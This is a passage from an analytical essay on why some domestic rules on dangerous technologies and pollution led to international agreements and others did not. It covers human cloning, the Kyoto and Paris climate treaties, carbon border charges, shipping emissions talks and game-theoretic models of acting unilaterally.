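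### How far domestic law explains the failure

Countries had defined forbidden cloning differently in their own rules before they tried to agree on a common definition. A government that already licensed research cloning would have had to change its law, and perhaps close laboratories, to join a total ban. Finland's delegate said he could not support any solution that would "prejudge national legislation", according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Belgium, Britain, China and Japan also rejected a text that might rule out research they allowed, although they all wanted to ban reproductive cloning.

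Domestic law explains much less about the countries that opposed the narrow treaty, because a country with a total ban could have joined it without changing its laws. In the votes on the declaration, countries' positions matched their national laws only loosely.

| Country | National law on research cloning in early 2005 | Vote on the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Allowed | Against |
| Britain | Allowed with a licence | Against |
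| Canada | Banned | Against |
| France | Banned | Against |
| Norway | Banned | Against |
| Spain | Banned | Against |
| Australia | Banned | For |
| Germany | Banned | For |
| United States | No federal ban | For |

France had banned research cloning in August 2004, but its delegate said it did not want to impose its own law on countries that disagreed. The United States campaigned for a worldwide ban that was tougher than its own law (The Washington Times, 2003), since Congress had not enacted such a ban at home. In 2002, Spain had cited its domestic ban as a reason for a total ban. It voted against the declaration in 2005 under a new government, which had not yet changed that law.

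The supporters of a total ban therefore had a choice, and their moral objection to destroying embryos influenced that choice more than any statute did. Their position suggests that they also had a tactical reason to hold out. Everyone wanted to prohibit reproductive cloning, so a treaty on it was a good opportunity to restrict research cloning too. Once a treaty banning only reproductive cloning existed, the countries that allowed research cloning would have had little reason to negotiate a second one.

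The ozone negotiators also started with incompatible domestic rules, but they compromised by limiting total production and then bargaining over percentages. Governments could not compromise this way on cloning. People who thought destroying any embryo was wrong would not have accepted destroying fewer, and even a five-year pause would have required the other side to give up research it considered valuable.

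Supporters of the narrow ban could still have signed a treaty among themselves. They chose not to because they thought only a nearly universal treaty would work, since a clinic could move to a country that had not joined. A cloning treaty had no obvious equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, because a country hosting a clinic would not need to export anything.

### Were national bans enough?

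One reply is that the treaty's failure did not matter, because national bans and professional norms were already preventing human cloning. The United Nations University report predicted in 2007 that cloned people were only a matter of time without a worldwide ban, but nearly two decades later no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. A company linked to the Raelian religious movement announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

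This record is weaker evidence that the bans worked than it seems, because cloning a person would also be difficult and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone monkeys by the same method until 2017. Few people want a cloned child enough to accept such odds, especially when other fertility treatments are available. The bans probably deterred reputable doctors and universities, but it is impossible to tell from the number of births how much difference they made beyond these obstacles.

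The gene-editing scandal in China is a better test of national rules than cloning, because the technique was easier to use. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. Chinese ministry rules from 2003 prohibited such procedures, and most scientists in the field thought it far too early to try them. But the rules carried no specific criminal penalty, so in 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

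China then changed its criminal law. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Before that, China had also relied on ministry regulations to prohibit reproductive cloning. The French and German treaty plan had listed penalties among the subjects to negotiate, and China supported a narrow ban. A treaty might therefore have led China to criminalize reproductive cloning more than a decade earlier.

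A cloning treaty would probably not have stopped He Jiankui, because editing an embryo's genes is not cloning. British law covered both by then. In 2008, the UK Parliament had replaced the 2001 offence with a rule that doctors could implant only embryos made by fertilisation and with unaltered DNA. It later allowed an exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. A national legislature could broaden its ban in this way much more easily than treaty members who disagreed about embryo research.

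Another weakness of professional norms is that they work best on people who depend on their profession's approval. The laboratory guidelines for genetic research spread largely through public funders, but a private clinic with paying patients does not need a research grant. National law can reach such a clinic, but only in countries that have passed one. The Chinese gene-editing scandal showed that this danger was real, but it did not lead to a treaty either. The World Health Organization appointed an expert committee, which in 2021 recommended standards for national regulators and an international register of gene-editing research.

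## Domestic climate policy and the lack of binding emission limits

Governments have never concluded a worldwide treaty on cloning, but they have concluded three on climate change, and almost every country has joined at least two of them. Even so, no climate treaty currently sets a binding limit on a country's total greenhouse gas emissions. Many countries tax or limit emissions at home, and a few have done so since the early 1990s.

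### What the treaties require

The first treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, sets no numerical limits on emissions. It commits countries to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate and requires them to report their emissions. It also sets a non-binding goal for rich countries to return their emissions to earlier levels by 2000. Sunstein attributes the lack of limits to strong resistance from the United States.

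The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits, but only for rich countries and the former Soviet bloc. Together they had to cut their average emissions in the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012, to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The European Union had to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 per cent and Japan by 6 per cent. But the United States never ratified the protocol, so its limit never took legal effect. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. Canada withdrew in the last weeks of the first period. Japan and Russia declined to take on targets for the second, which ended in 2020, and governments did not agree on a third.

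The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty with some binding duties, although people sometimes call it voluntary. Each member must set a national target, submit a new one every five years, take measures aimed at meeting it and report on progress. Members are not required to meet their targets, so a government that promised a 50 per cent cut in emissions and achieved 10 per cent would not break the agreement merely by falling short.

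### Taxes that depended on other countries

Finland introduced the first carbon tax in January 1990, at little more than one euro per tonne of carbon dioxide in today's currency. Norway and Sweden followed in 1991 and Denmark in 1992. Sweden's tax was much higher, at about $40 a tonne. In 1993, the Swedish government cut manufacturers' rate to a quarter of the household rate because their foreign competitors paid no such tax. Norway taxed offshore oil and gas production but exempted the coal and coke that its metal smelters used.

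These taxes gave companies a reason to want the same tax abroad. But an exemption at home solved their problem sooner and more reliably than a treaty could. Biotechnology companies had similarly preferred looser laboratory rules to worldwide ones.

In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax for the European Community, based half on a fuel's carbon content and half on its energy content. It would have started at the equivalent of $3 a barrel of oil and risen to $10 by 2000. However, it would have taken effect only if other industrialised countries, above all the United States and Japan, adopted similar measures. Unlike the deadline in the American tanker law of 1972, this condition gave other governments no reason to negotiate, because if the United States did nothing, no company, American or otherwise, would have to pay the tax.

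The United States came close to meeting the condition. In February 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, known as the BTU (British thermal unit) tax, mainly to reduce the budget deficit. The House of Representatives passed it in May by 219 votes to 213, but manufacturers lobbied hard against it, and David Boren, a Democratic senator from the oil state of Oklahoma, held a deciding vote on the Senate Finance Committee. Congress settled for raising the motor fuel tax by 4.3 cents a gallon. In Europe, tax laws needed every government's consent, and Britain refused to let the Community set any taxes. At the end of 1994 the Community's leaders left the matter to each country.

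For years, the United States did little domestically about climate change. Sunstein observes that the international agreement came first, unlike in the ozone case, and prompted a few modest American measures, such as annual estimates of emissions.

### How the Senate limited what other countries could get

In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that asked President Clinton not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. It also asked him not to accept emission limits unless developing countries accepted limits of their own "within the same compliance period". Opponents of American AI rules now raise the same objection about China.

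Sunstein points out that even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, because it gave developing countries an extra ten years to cut their use of CFCs. Developing countries were very unlikely to accept this condition, so the resolution amounted to advice to accept no emission limits.

American negotiators at Kyoto tried to stay close to the Senate's terms. They asked for emissions to stabilise rather than fall, a ten-year delay, a baseline of 1995 instead of 1990, and some limit on developing countries' emissions. They lost on most of these points, but the United States signed the protocol in 1998. Congress then barred the EPA from spending money to carry it out. The Clinton administration said it would not ask for ratification without "meaningful participation" by developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Neither president submitted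 it to the Senate, so the 95–0 vote was not on the protocol itself.

The next serious attempt at a domestic limit was a bill that the House passed by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. It would have capped most American emissions and let companies trade permits, to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020. That December, at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen, President Obama offered other governments a cut "in the range of 17 per cent", and the American submission tied the figure to the expected law. The domestic bill therefore determined the international offer. But Democratic leaders in the Senate could not find the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster, and abandoned the effort in July 2010 without a floor vote.

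Obama therefore went into the Paris talks with only the powers that existing law gave him. In 2009 the EPA had formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate emissions from cars under the Clean Air Act. It later also wrote rules for power plants. The American target for Paris, a cut of 26–28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, relied heavily on these regulations. The administration could argue that it needed no new consent from the Senate as long as the agreement did not make the target itself binding.

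The word "shall" was important in the Paris negotiations, as it had been in the ozone amendment of 1977. On the last day of the conference, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets. The United States could not accept this, so officials changed the word to "should" and presented the change as a technical correction. Obama joined the agreement in September 2016 on his own authority.

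The Senate was only one of the reasons the targets were non-binding. China and India had resisted binding limits on themselves since the 1990s, and the Copenhagen conference had shown how little governments would accept from each other. The European Union and many small island states wanted stronger legal terms, but American politics left almost no chance of an agreement that had such terms and included the United States. Because the United States joined without Senate approval, it could also leave easily. It left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and has since left again.

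### Did the expected costs defeat Kyoto?

In his 2007 comparison of the two protocols, Sunstein argues that the United States supported Montreal and rejected Kyoto mainly because of what it expected to gain and lose at home. His figures for Kyoto, in billions of 1990 dollars, come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | All parties comply with Kyoto | United States complies alone |
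|---|---:|---:|
| Benefits to the United States | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the United States | 325 | 325 |
| Net result | −313 | −325 |

For ozone, the EPA had expected the benefits to the United States to far exceed the costs, even if it acted alone. Kyoto looked so much worse partly because it would have done little to slow warming. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C, because it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest and required only modest cuts from the others. They also expected the United States to suffer less from warming than most countries.

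The cost estimate depended on how freely countries could trade emission permits. If American companies could buy permits anywhere in the world, Kyoto would cost them $91 billion, but if they could not trade at all, it would cost $852 billion. The $325 billion figure assumes trading among the countries with limits. Estimates from other studies varied even more. An early Clinton administration analysis found that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to an average family's energy bill by 2010, while an industry-funded study put the total cost per household at $2,700. Sunstein calls the industry figures wildly inflated but notes that they got a lot of publicity.

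He uses the numbers to show what influential people believed, and does not vouch for their accuracy. Other countries' targets also fit his account. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and by 1997 its emissions had already fallen 30 per cent below that because its economy had collapsed, so it could expect to sell its spare permits. Germany's emissions had fallen 10 per cent, largely because East German industry had closed after reunification, and Britain's had fallen 5 per cent. The Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline had given the United States no credit for its aerosol ban, whereas Kyoto's 1990 baseline gave countries credit for falls in emissions that mostly had nothing to do with climate policy. The United States would have paid the most because its economy had grown.

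Daniel Magraw, an American official from 1992 to 2001, disputes both the numbers and their influence in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* (2008). He argues that nobody can put a meaningful price on outcomes such as the Gulf Stream shutting down, and that it makes little sense to judge Kyoto alone, because governments meant it to be the first of several agreements. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions. If American cuts had later brought China and India into a treaty, that benefit would belong in the calculation too, but no one could estimate how likely that was.

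Magraw also doubts that any cost-benefit analysis did much to set American policy. Government agencies disagreed and had no commonly accepted analysis. He gives more weight to politics, including Congress's dislike of regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and the Senate's general reluctance to approve environmental treaties. The Senate had not even approved the Law of the Sea Convention, which Clinton, Bush, industry and the security establishment all supported. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, the president reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Three people who were there told Magraw this, although they remembered the words differently.

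The dates support Magraw on one point, since Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000 and their estimates cannot explain how senators voted in 1997. But Magraw's political explanations fit the Bush years better than they fit the 1997 resolution, which every voting Democrat supported. The resolution mentions job losses, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs. Senators did not need an economic model to believe that Kyoto would be expensive and would leave out some of their country's main competitors, and Sunstein's argument requires little more than that belief.

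Sunstein had suggested that a worldwide emissions trading system that included China might win American support. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Terry Dinan, its climate adviser, accept that expected costs and benefits matter, but argue that such a system would not improve them for the United States. Trading would lower the total cost of cutting emissions, but China would join only if it received enough permits to cover its expected growth. The United States would then have to receive far fewer permits than it needed and buy the rest. In effect, Americans would pay China to cut emissions, which would make the bargain better for China and worse for the United States.

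Their comment also includes estimates of how much a warming of 2.5°C would harm the five largest emitters.

| | Share of world emissions in 2000 | Share of emissions, 1850–2002 | Expected damage, as a share of GDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 20.6% | 29.3% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 7.6% | 0.22% |
| European Union | 14.0% | 26.5% | 2.83% |
| Russia | 5.7% | 8.1% | −0.65% (a gain) |
| India | 5.6% | 2.2% | 4.93% |

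By these estimates, Europe stood to lose about six times as much as the United States relative to the size of its economy, which is consistent with its stronger support for emission limits. India stood to lose the most, but it was much poorer and had caused little of the problem. Russia expected to gain from warming but ratified Kyoto anyway, which makes more sense given its spare emission permits.

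Orszag and Dinan's more important criticism is that such estimates hide the worst risks. Nordhaus and Boyer had included a small chance that warming would destroy a quarter of the world's income, but they converted it into a much smaller, certain loss. People don't usually think about disasters this way. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though the premiums probably exceed their expected loss. If American politicians had thought of emission cuts as insurance, they might have accepted them even with the same costs and expected benefits.

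### Domestic rules that did move other governments

Emissions trading moved from domestic law into international law and back. In 1990 the United States created a market in permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The market's success was a major reason American negotiators insisted on including emissions trading in the Kyoto Protocol, despite European doubts. The United States then never ratified the protocol, while the European Union built what was then the largest carbon market, partly to meet its Kyoto target.

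The European carbon market opened in 2005 and caps the total emissions of power stations and heavy industry. Companies must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. By 2024, emissions from the sectors it covered had fallen to about half their 2005 level, although cheaper renewable energy and other policies contributed. South Korea opened a national carbon market in 2015 and China opened one in 2021, both after years of advice from European officials. This is good evidence that one country's rule can serve as a template for another's, as the American laboratory guidelines did, but it has not led to a treaty that requires any country to have a carbon market.

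The EU used access to its airports to regulate emissions from foreign airlines. From January 2012, European law required airlines to hold emission permits for all flights to and from the EU, including the parts of a journey outside European airspace. Other governments reacted angrily. China told its airlines not to comply, and Airbus complained that Chinese orders for its aircraft were being held up. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to forbid American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, to give the UN's civil aviation agency time to agree on an alternative.

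The agency had discussed the subject since Kyoto with little result. In 2013 its members agreed to design a worldwide scheme, and in 2016 they adopted one. It lets airlines' emissions grow as long as they pay for reductions elsewhere, and it is voluntary for countries until 2027. The timing suggests that the European rule pushed governments into an agreement they would otherwise have put off. But the scheme is much weaker than the European rule, because other governments could also make threats.

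The Kigali Amendment, which governments added to the Montreal Protocol in October 2016, is the best example of a binding climate rule that followed domestic ones. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners and include FC-134a, the substitute DuPont was planning to sell in 1987. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The amendment requires countries to cut their production and use of HFCs by at least 80 per cent, and gives developing countries longer to do so. UN scientists estimate that it will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, at least ten times what Nordhaus and Boyer expected from Kyoto.

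The EU restricted HFCs in new cars in 2006 and in 2014 ordered a 79 per cent cut in supply by 2030. The EPA banned some uses in 2015. The European rules showed that industry could comply and created demand for newer refrigerants. The American rule probably mattered less, because small island states had proposed an amendment in 2009 and the United States had supported the idea for years before it restricted HFCs at home. A court struck down much of the American rule in 2017, but in 2020 Congress ordered nearly the same cuts as the Kigali Amendment. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, had patented replacements and lobbied for approval.

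A few companies make most refrigerants, and customers can switch to a new one without changing how they live. Governments also already had a treaty with a fund for poorer countries and restrictions on trade with countries outside it. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from almost every kind of economic activity. Magraw makes this point and thinks Sunstein underestimates how broad the problem is. Europe also has much less influence over a power station in Ohio than over an airline that flies to Frankfurt, because the power station doesn't need to do business in Europe.

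### Climate rules in 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). A month later it gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 convention, which it had been the first industrialised country to ratify. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Lawyers disagree on whether a later president could rejoin the convention under the Senate's 1992 approval or would need a new vote.

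The United States is also repealing the domestic rules behind its pledges. On 12 February, EPA announced that it had withdrawn its 2009 endangerment finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles (*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In September it repealed the limits on power plants, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*. It also proposed to give up its authority to set new ones (Center for Biological Diversity, *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding*, 2026). Without an official finding of danger, a lawsuit like the one over CFCs would be much harder to win.

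A UN report in October found that emissions across the G20, a group of the largest economies, slowed in 2025, with the United States the major exception. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reported that the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century if other countries keep their pledges. That is 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate from the year before, partly because of the American reversal.

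Europe's carbon border adjustment mechanism makes importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen pay roughly what European producers pay for their emissions. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government that taxes its steelmakers' emissions keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. This gives other countries a reason to adopt carbon prices without a treaty. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market.

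European negotiators reached a provisional deal on 1 December to strengthen the carbon border charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) also described the deal as an expansion. Iceland and Norway will apply the charge from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). Both countries already take part in the European carbon market, so their adoption of the charge is weak evidence that it can persuade outsiders.

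India, South Africa and other countries object that Europe imposed the charge without their agreement. Medinilla (2026), in *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, writes that many see it as unfair to developing countries because it makes selling in Europe more expensive and limits how they can industrialise. The dispute intensified at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Medinilla adds that countries with cheap renewable electricity could gain an advantage in Europe if they can afford to invest in cleaner factories, but many cannot borrow on good terms. The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar complaint by giving developing countries more time to comply and a fund to help them do so, neither of which Europe's charge offers.

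Shipping is the clearest test of whether European rules can still lead to global ones. Since 2024 the EU has charged ships that call at its ports for their emissions. In April 2025 a majority at the International Maritime Organization approved a worldwide scheme, after Saudi Arabia called for a vote and the American delegation walked out, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Ships whose emissions per unit of fuel energy exceeded a limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping.

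The scheme would amend MARPOL, the convention that the United States had strengthened in the 1970s by threatening to keep badly equipped tankers out of its ports. This time the United States used threats to prevent a rule. It warned that countries supporting the scheme could face trade and port restrictions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. In October 2025 governments voted to postpone adoption for a year, and IMO (2025) said they would keep working towards consensus.

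UN shipping talks that ended on 4 December 2026 produced only an outline for a new text, with rules to enter into force in 2029 and apply to ships from 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that the outline leaves the targets undecided and could let companies that miss them invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a fund. Those companies might profit from the investments. Most countries, including China and Brazil, had supported the original scheme.

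The main shipowners' association still wants a global rule to replace regional carbon charges, so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Regulated companies are asking for international rules, as they did in the earlier cases where domestic rules contributed to a treaty, but so far their support has not outweighed American and Saudi opposition. Negotiations resume in April 2027.

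Small island states have also turned to the courts. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, at the request of the UN General Assembly, gave its opinion on what international law requires of countries on climate change. It found that all countries have a duty to take care not to cause significant harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. It also found that each member of the Paris Agreement must set a target that reflects its highest possible ambition. A country that fails to act on fossil fuels, for instance one that continues to subsidise them, may be breaking international law.

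The opinion is not binding, but it gives lawyers and negotiators a stronger argument than the text of the Paris Agreement alone. Carbon Brief reported that after the December shipping talks, Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said island nations were willing to take their fight elsewhere, for example back to the court. A binding judgment would require the consent of the country they sued, and the United States withdrew its general consent to such cases in 1986.

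## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

Climate policy lacked almost every advantage that CFC policy had, so comparing only those two cannot show which advantage mattered. The other five cases help because each had some of the advantages and lacked others. The table lists the first major domestic rule in each case, what followed, and whether seven possible conditions for success held. The judgements about the conditions are rough, and several could reasonably go the other way.

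| | CFCs | Oil tankers | Nuclear power | Missiles | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First major domestic rule | US aerosol ban, 1978 | US tanker law, 1972 | US licensing law, 1954 | US export directive, 1982 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | National bans from 1997 | Finnish carbon tax, 1990 |
| Years to an international result | 9 | 1 | 32 (accidents), 40 (reactor safety) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 (first treaty), 7 (Kyoto) |
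| Form of the result | Treaty with limits | Treaty with equipment rules | Treaties with few technical limits | Informal regime | Similar guidelines in about 30 countries | Non-binding declaration | Treaties, but no binding national limits today |
| Trigger event | Ozone hole, 1985, after talks began | None in 1973, spills before later changes | Chernobyl, 1986 | None | None | News of Dolly, 1997 | No single event |
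| Acting alone pays | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Regulated firms want rivals bound | From 1986 | Partly | Only on liability | No sign of it | No | No | In a few industries |
| First mover controls a market or supply | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with six allies | Research money only | No | Partly |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes | At first | No | No | No |
| Compliance is cheap | Mostly | For new ships | Yes, for what the treaties ask | Mostly | Mostly | Only for a narrow ban | No |
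| Others can observe compliance | Mostly | Equipment yes, discharges no | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Mostly |
| States agree on what to limit | From 1986 | By compromise | Institutions, not designs | After long talks | Yes | No | The gases, not the shares |

### Alliances and threats

The alliance of environmentalists and regulated firms that DeSombre describes succeeds only if their government can also credibly threaten trade restrictions. A government with a large market can do so, but it may not want to quarrel with trading partners unless influential people at home ask it to.

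DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, traced the origins of 13 American laws that used or threatened import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. The title refers to a familiar explanation of bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers because they were good for business. The 13 laws drew similar support. Existing rules had put an American industry at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, so it joined environmentalists in asking for restrictions.

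The success rate of such attempts depends on what one counts. DeSombre, in *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy*, points out that the most successful threats are those a government never has to carry out. The United States threatened many environmental restrictions that it did not impose, and in many of those cases the other country changed its behaviour, arguably because of the threat. Counting only imposed sanctions would leave out these successes, but counting threats could credit them with changes that countries made for other reasons.

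The best-known dispute was about tuna. The United States limited how many dolphins its tuna fleet could kill and banned imports of tuna from countries whose fleets did more harm. Panels under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty of the time, ruled against the import ban in 1991 and 1994. Even so, the countries that fished in the eastern Pacific agreed on voluntary limits in 1992 and on a binding treaty in 1998.

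Trade law makes some threats to close a market easier to carry out than others. Under GATT rules, a country that bans a harmful product at home can also ban imports of it. Its legal case for a ban is weaker if the product is harmless but the method of producing it is not, as with tuna caught in ways that kill dolphins. This is one reason why control of a market helps more with some dangers than with others. A spray can contains the gas that the importing country wants to keep out, and a tanker enters port with the hull that the country regulates, but a cloning clinic may export nothing that other countries could ban.

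DeSombre's theory fits the tanker rules and the later ozone talks well. It fits missile export controls less well, because American officials pushed for common rules without any visible campaign by exporters, and Congress required sanctions only after the regime existed. It also doesn't explain how the laboratory guidelines spread, since scientists and research funders copied them without much pressure.

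### A simple model of acting alone

A state gains from restricting a dangerous technology on its own if the benefit to it is greater than the cost of compliance plus the competitive loss. A treaty removes most of the competitive loss, because rivals have to follow the rule too, and adds the benefit of their restraint.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. The "narrow" climate-like treaty leaves out many large polluters, as Kyoto did, and the "broad" one includes them.

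| | Ozone-like | Climate-like, narrow treaty | Climate-like, broad treaty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefit from the state's own restraint | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of compliance | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Competitive loss if it acts alone | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Competitive loss that remains under a treaty | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Benefit from other countries' restraint | 15 | 4 | 12 |
| **Net result of acting alone** | **5** | **−11** | **−11** |
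| **Net result of joining the treaty** | **22** | **−6** | **4** |
| **Net result of staying out while others comply** | **15** | **4** | **12** |

In the ozone-like case, the state gains 5 by acting alone (10 − 2 − 3) and 22 under a treaty (10 + 15 − 2 − 1), so it has good reason to regulate at home and then seek an agreement. In the climate-like case, it loses by acting alone, and a narrow treaty only reduces the loss. A broad treaty would make it better off than no treaty.

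The last row shows why that may not be enough. If the other countries would keep the broad treaty without this state, it gets 12 by staying out and only 4 by joining, so it will stay out unless a penalty reduces its payoff by more than 8. Trade restrictions can impose such a penalty. Alternatively, the treaty can take effect only if this state joins, so that the state gets 4 by joining and nothing by staying out. The ozone-like state needs neither measure, because it does better inside the treaty in any case.

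The model also explains why a country can benefit from acting alone without its action leading to a treaty. Strict nuclear regulators and careful laboratories mainly protect people in their own countries. A domestic rule is more likely to lead to a treaty when it is worth having alone and would be worth much more if other countries adopted it.

People disagree most about the size of the competitive loss. Thomas Gladwin, Judith Ugelow and Ingo Walter interviewed European companies about American CFC policy (in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources*, 1982). They found that SC Johnson's market share had fallen from 8 to 7 per cent in the year after it stopped using CFCs, and that this made British firms wary of switching. Soft-foam makers said they could accept cuts, but only if requirements were identical across Europe and the United States.

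Studies of whole economies have found less to worry about. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) tracked 40 environmental measures in 24 industrialised countries from 1970 to 2000. The countries' policies became much more alike. The main cause was international law, including EU law, followed by governments learning from each other. Hungary, for example, copied Germany's strict limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water, although no international rule required it to. Competition for business, which would be expected to lead countries to match each other's weaker rules for factories, did not seem to play a role.

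This suggests that fears of a general race to weaker rules are exaggerated, though some regulated firms may still suffer losses. DeSombre notes that the reassuring studies mostly look at a country's whole economy, while the costs of a rule fall on one industry. That industry's lobbyists will emphasize its losses, whatever happens to national output.

The model's main weakness is that it treats a state as one person adding up costs and benefits, as Sunstein largely does in comparing the ozone and climate treaties. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national totals are of limited use in predicting what American politicians will do. An industry that expects large losses may defeat a rule that would give everyone else a small gain.

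### The argument for waiting

In DeSombre's theory, going first creates pressure for others to follow. Some economists expect nearly the opposite. The standard model is from Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*. Each country chooses how far to cut its pollution, given what the others are doing, and each further cut brings a smaller benefit than the last. When one country cuts more than its own interest requires, the last and most expensive cuts in other countries are no longer worthwhile. Those countries then cut a little less, which offsets part of the first country's effort.

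*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives a numerical example with five countries. At first, one country cuts emissions by 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. If the first country becomes more concerned about pollution and cuts 40, the others each drop to 46 and the total rises to 224, so the extra ten units produce a net gain of only six. With full cooperation, the total would be 397.

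Hoel's second result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that a domestic rule will lead to a treaty. A country that cuts emissions before negotiating weakens its position, because it can no longer trade those cuts for concessions. The total cut the countries agree on can then be smaller than if it had waited, leaving emissions higher.

Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter had made much the same argument about the American aerosol ban nine years earlier. The ban cut the American share of world CFC emissions from about half to roughly 20 per cent. They thought this gave other countries a free ride and may have seriously eroded American bargaining power, because the United States was now less of a polluter and more of a victim, and had less to offer in return for other countries' cuts.

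They were right about the next few years, since the talks were deadlocked until 1985. But the 1987 treaty went much further than the aerosol ban, which suggests that the United States had not used up its leverage. It could still restrict other uses of CFCs and close its large market. The three also expected further American cuts to bring small benefits unless other countries acted too, but the EPA later estimated that the benefits of acting alone would far exceed the costs.

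Hoel deliberately left out the possibility that other countries might copy the first one. Sturm and Weimann tested this possibility with 120 economics students in groups of five, with each student playing a country for ten rounds. In half of the groups, one player chose first and the others saw that choice before making their own. A purely selfish leader would have cut about 18 or 25 units, depending on the version of the game. Most leaders began by cutting about 80, roughly the best level for the group. Few of the other players followed, and most took advantage of the leaders.

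That is good evidence against relying on example alone, at least among economics students. But the leaders in the experiment could not restrict trade, close a port or refuse to sell anything. The players also knew all the costs and benefits from the start, so they could not learn anything about either from the leader's choice.

Governments rarely know so much. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, assumes that countries are unsure what pollution cuts will cost, that their costs are similar, and that one country discovers that cuts are cheap. Announcing this would not convince the others, because every country wants the others to do more. Making large cuts is more convincing, because a country with high costs would not want to make them. Other countries then learn that their own costs are probably low and cut more too. Brandt (2013) reaches a similar conclusion when early action shows that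 damage from pollution is high.

The aerosol ban gave European firms useful information. Gladwin and his co-authors reported that these firms could skip the research stage by buying the new American sprays and analysing them in a laboratory. By 1980 German manufacturers were labelling their reformulated cans "environmentally friendly". The information helped companies reformulate their sprays, but it did not persuade the larger European governments to require them to do so.

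Brandt warns that the government that regulates first is likely to be the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so on average it will be disappointed. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Trade can also change the result. Copeland and Taylor (2004), in *Free trade and global warming*, show that under free trade, emissions cuts by rich countries can make it in poorer countries' own interest to cut too, which does not happen in a model without trade. The models therefore differ on the direction of the effect as well as its size. Coleman (2014), in *Unilateral Climate Regulation*, starts from the point that any domestic climate rule will affect other countries' incentives to regulate, and asks how to design one that reduces global emissions the most.

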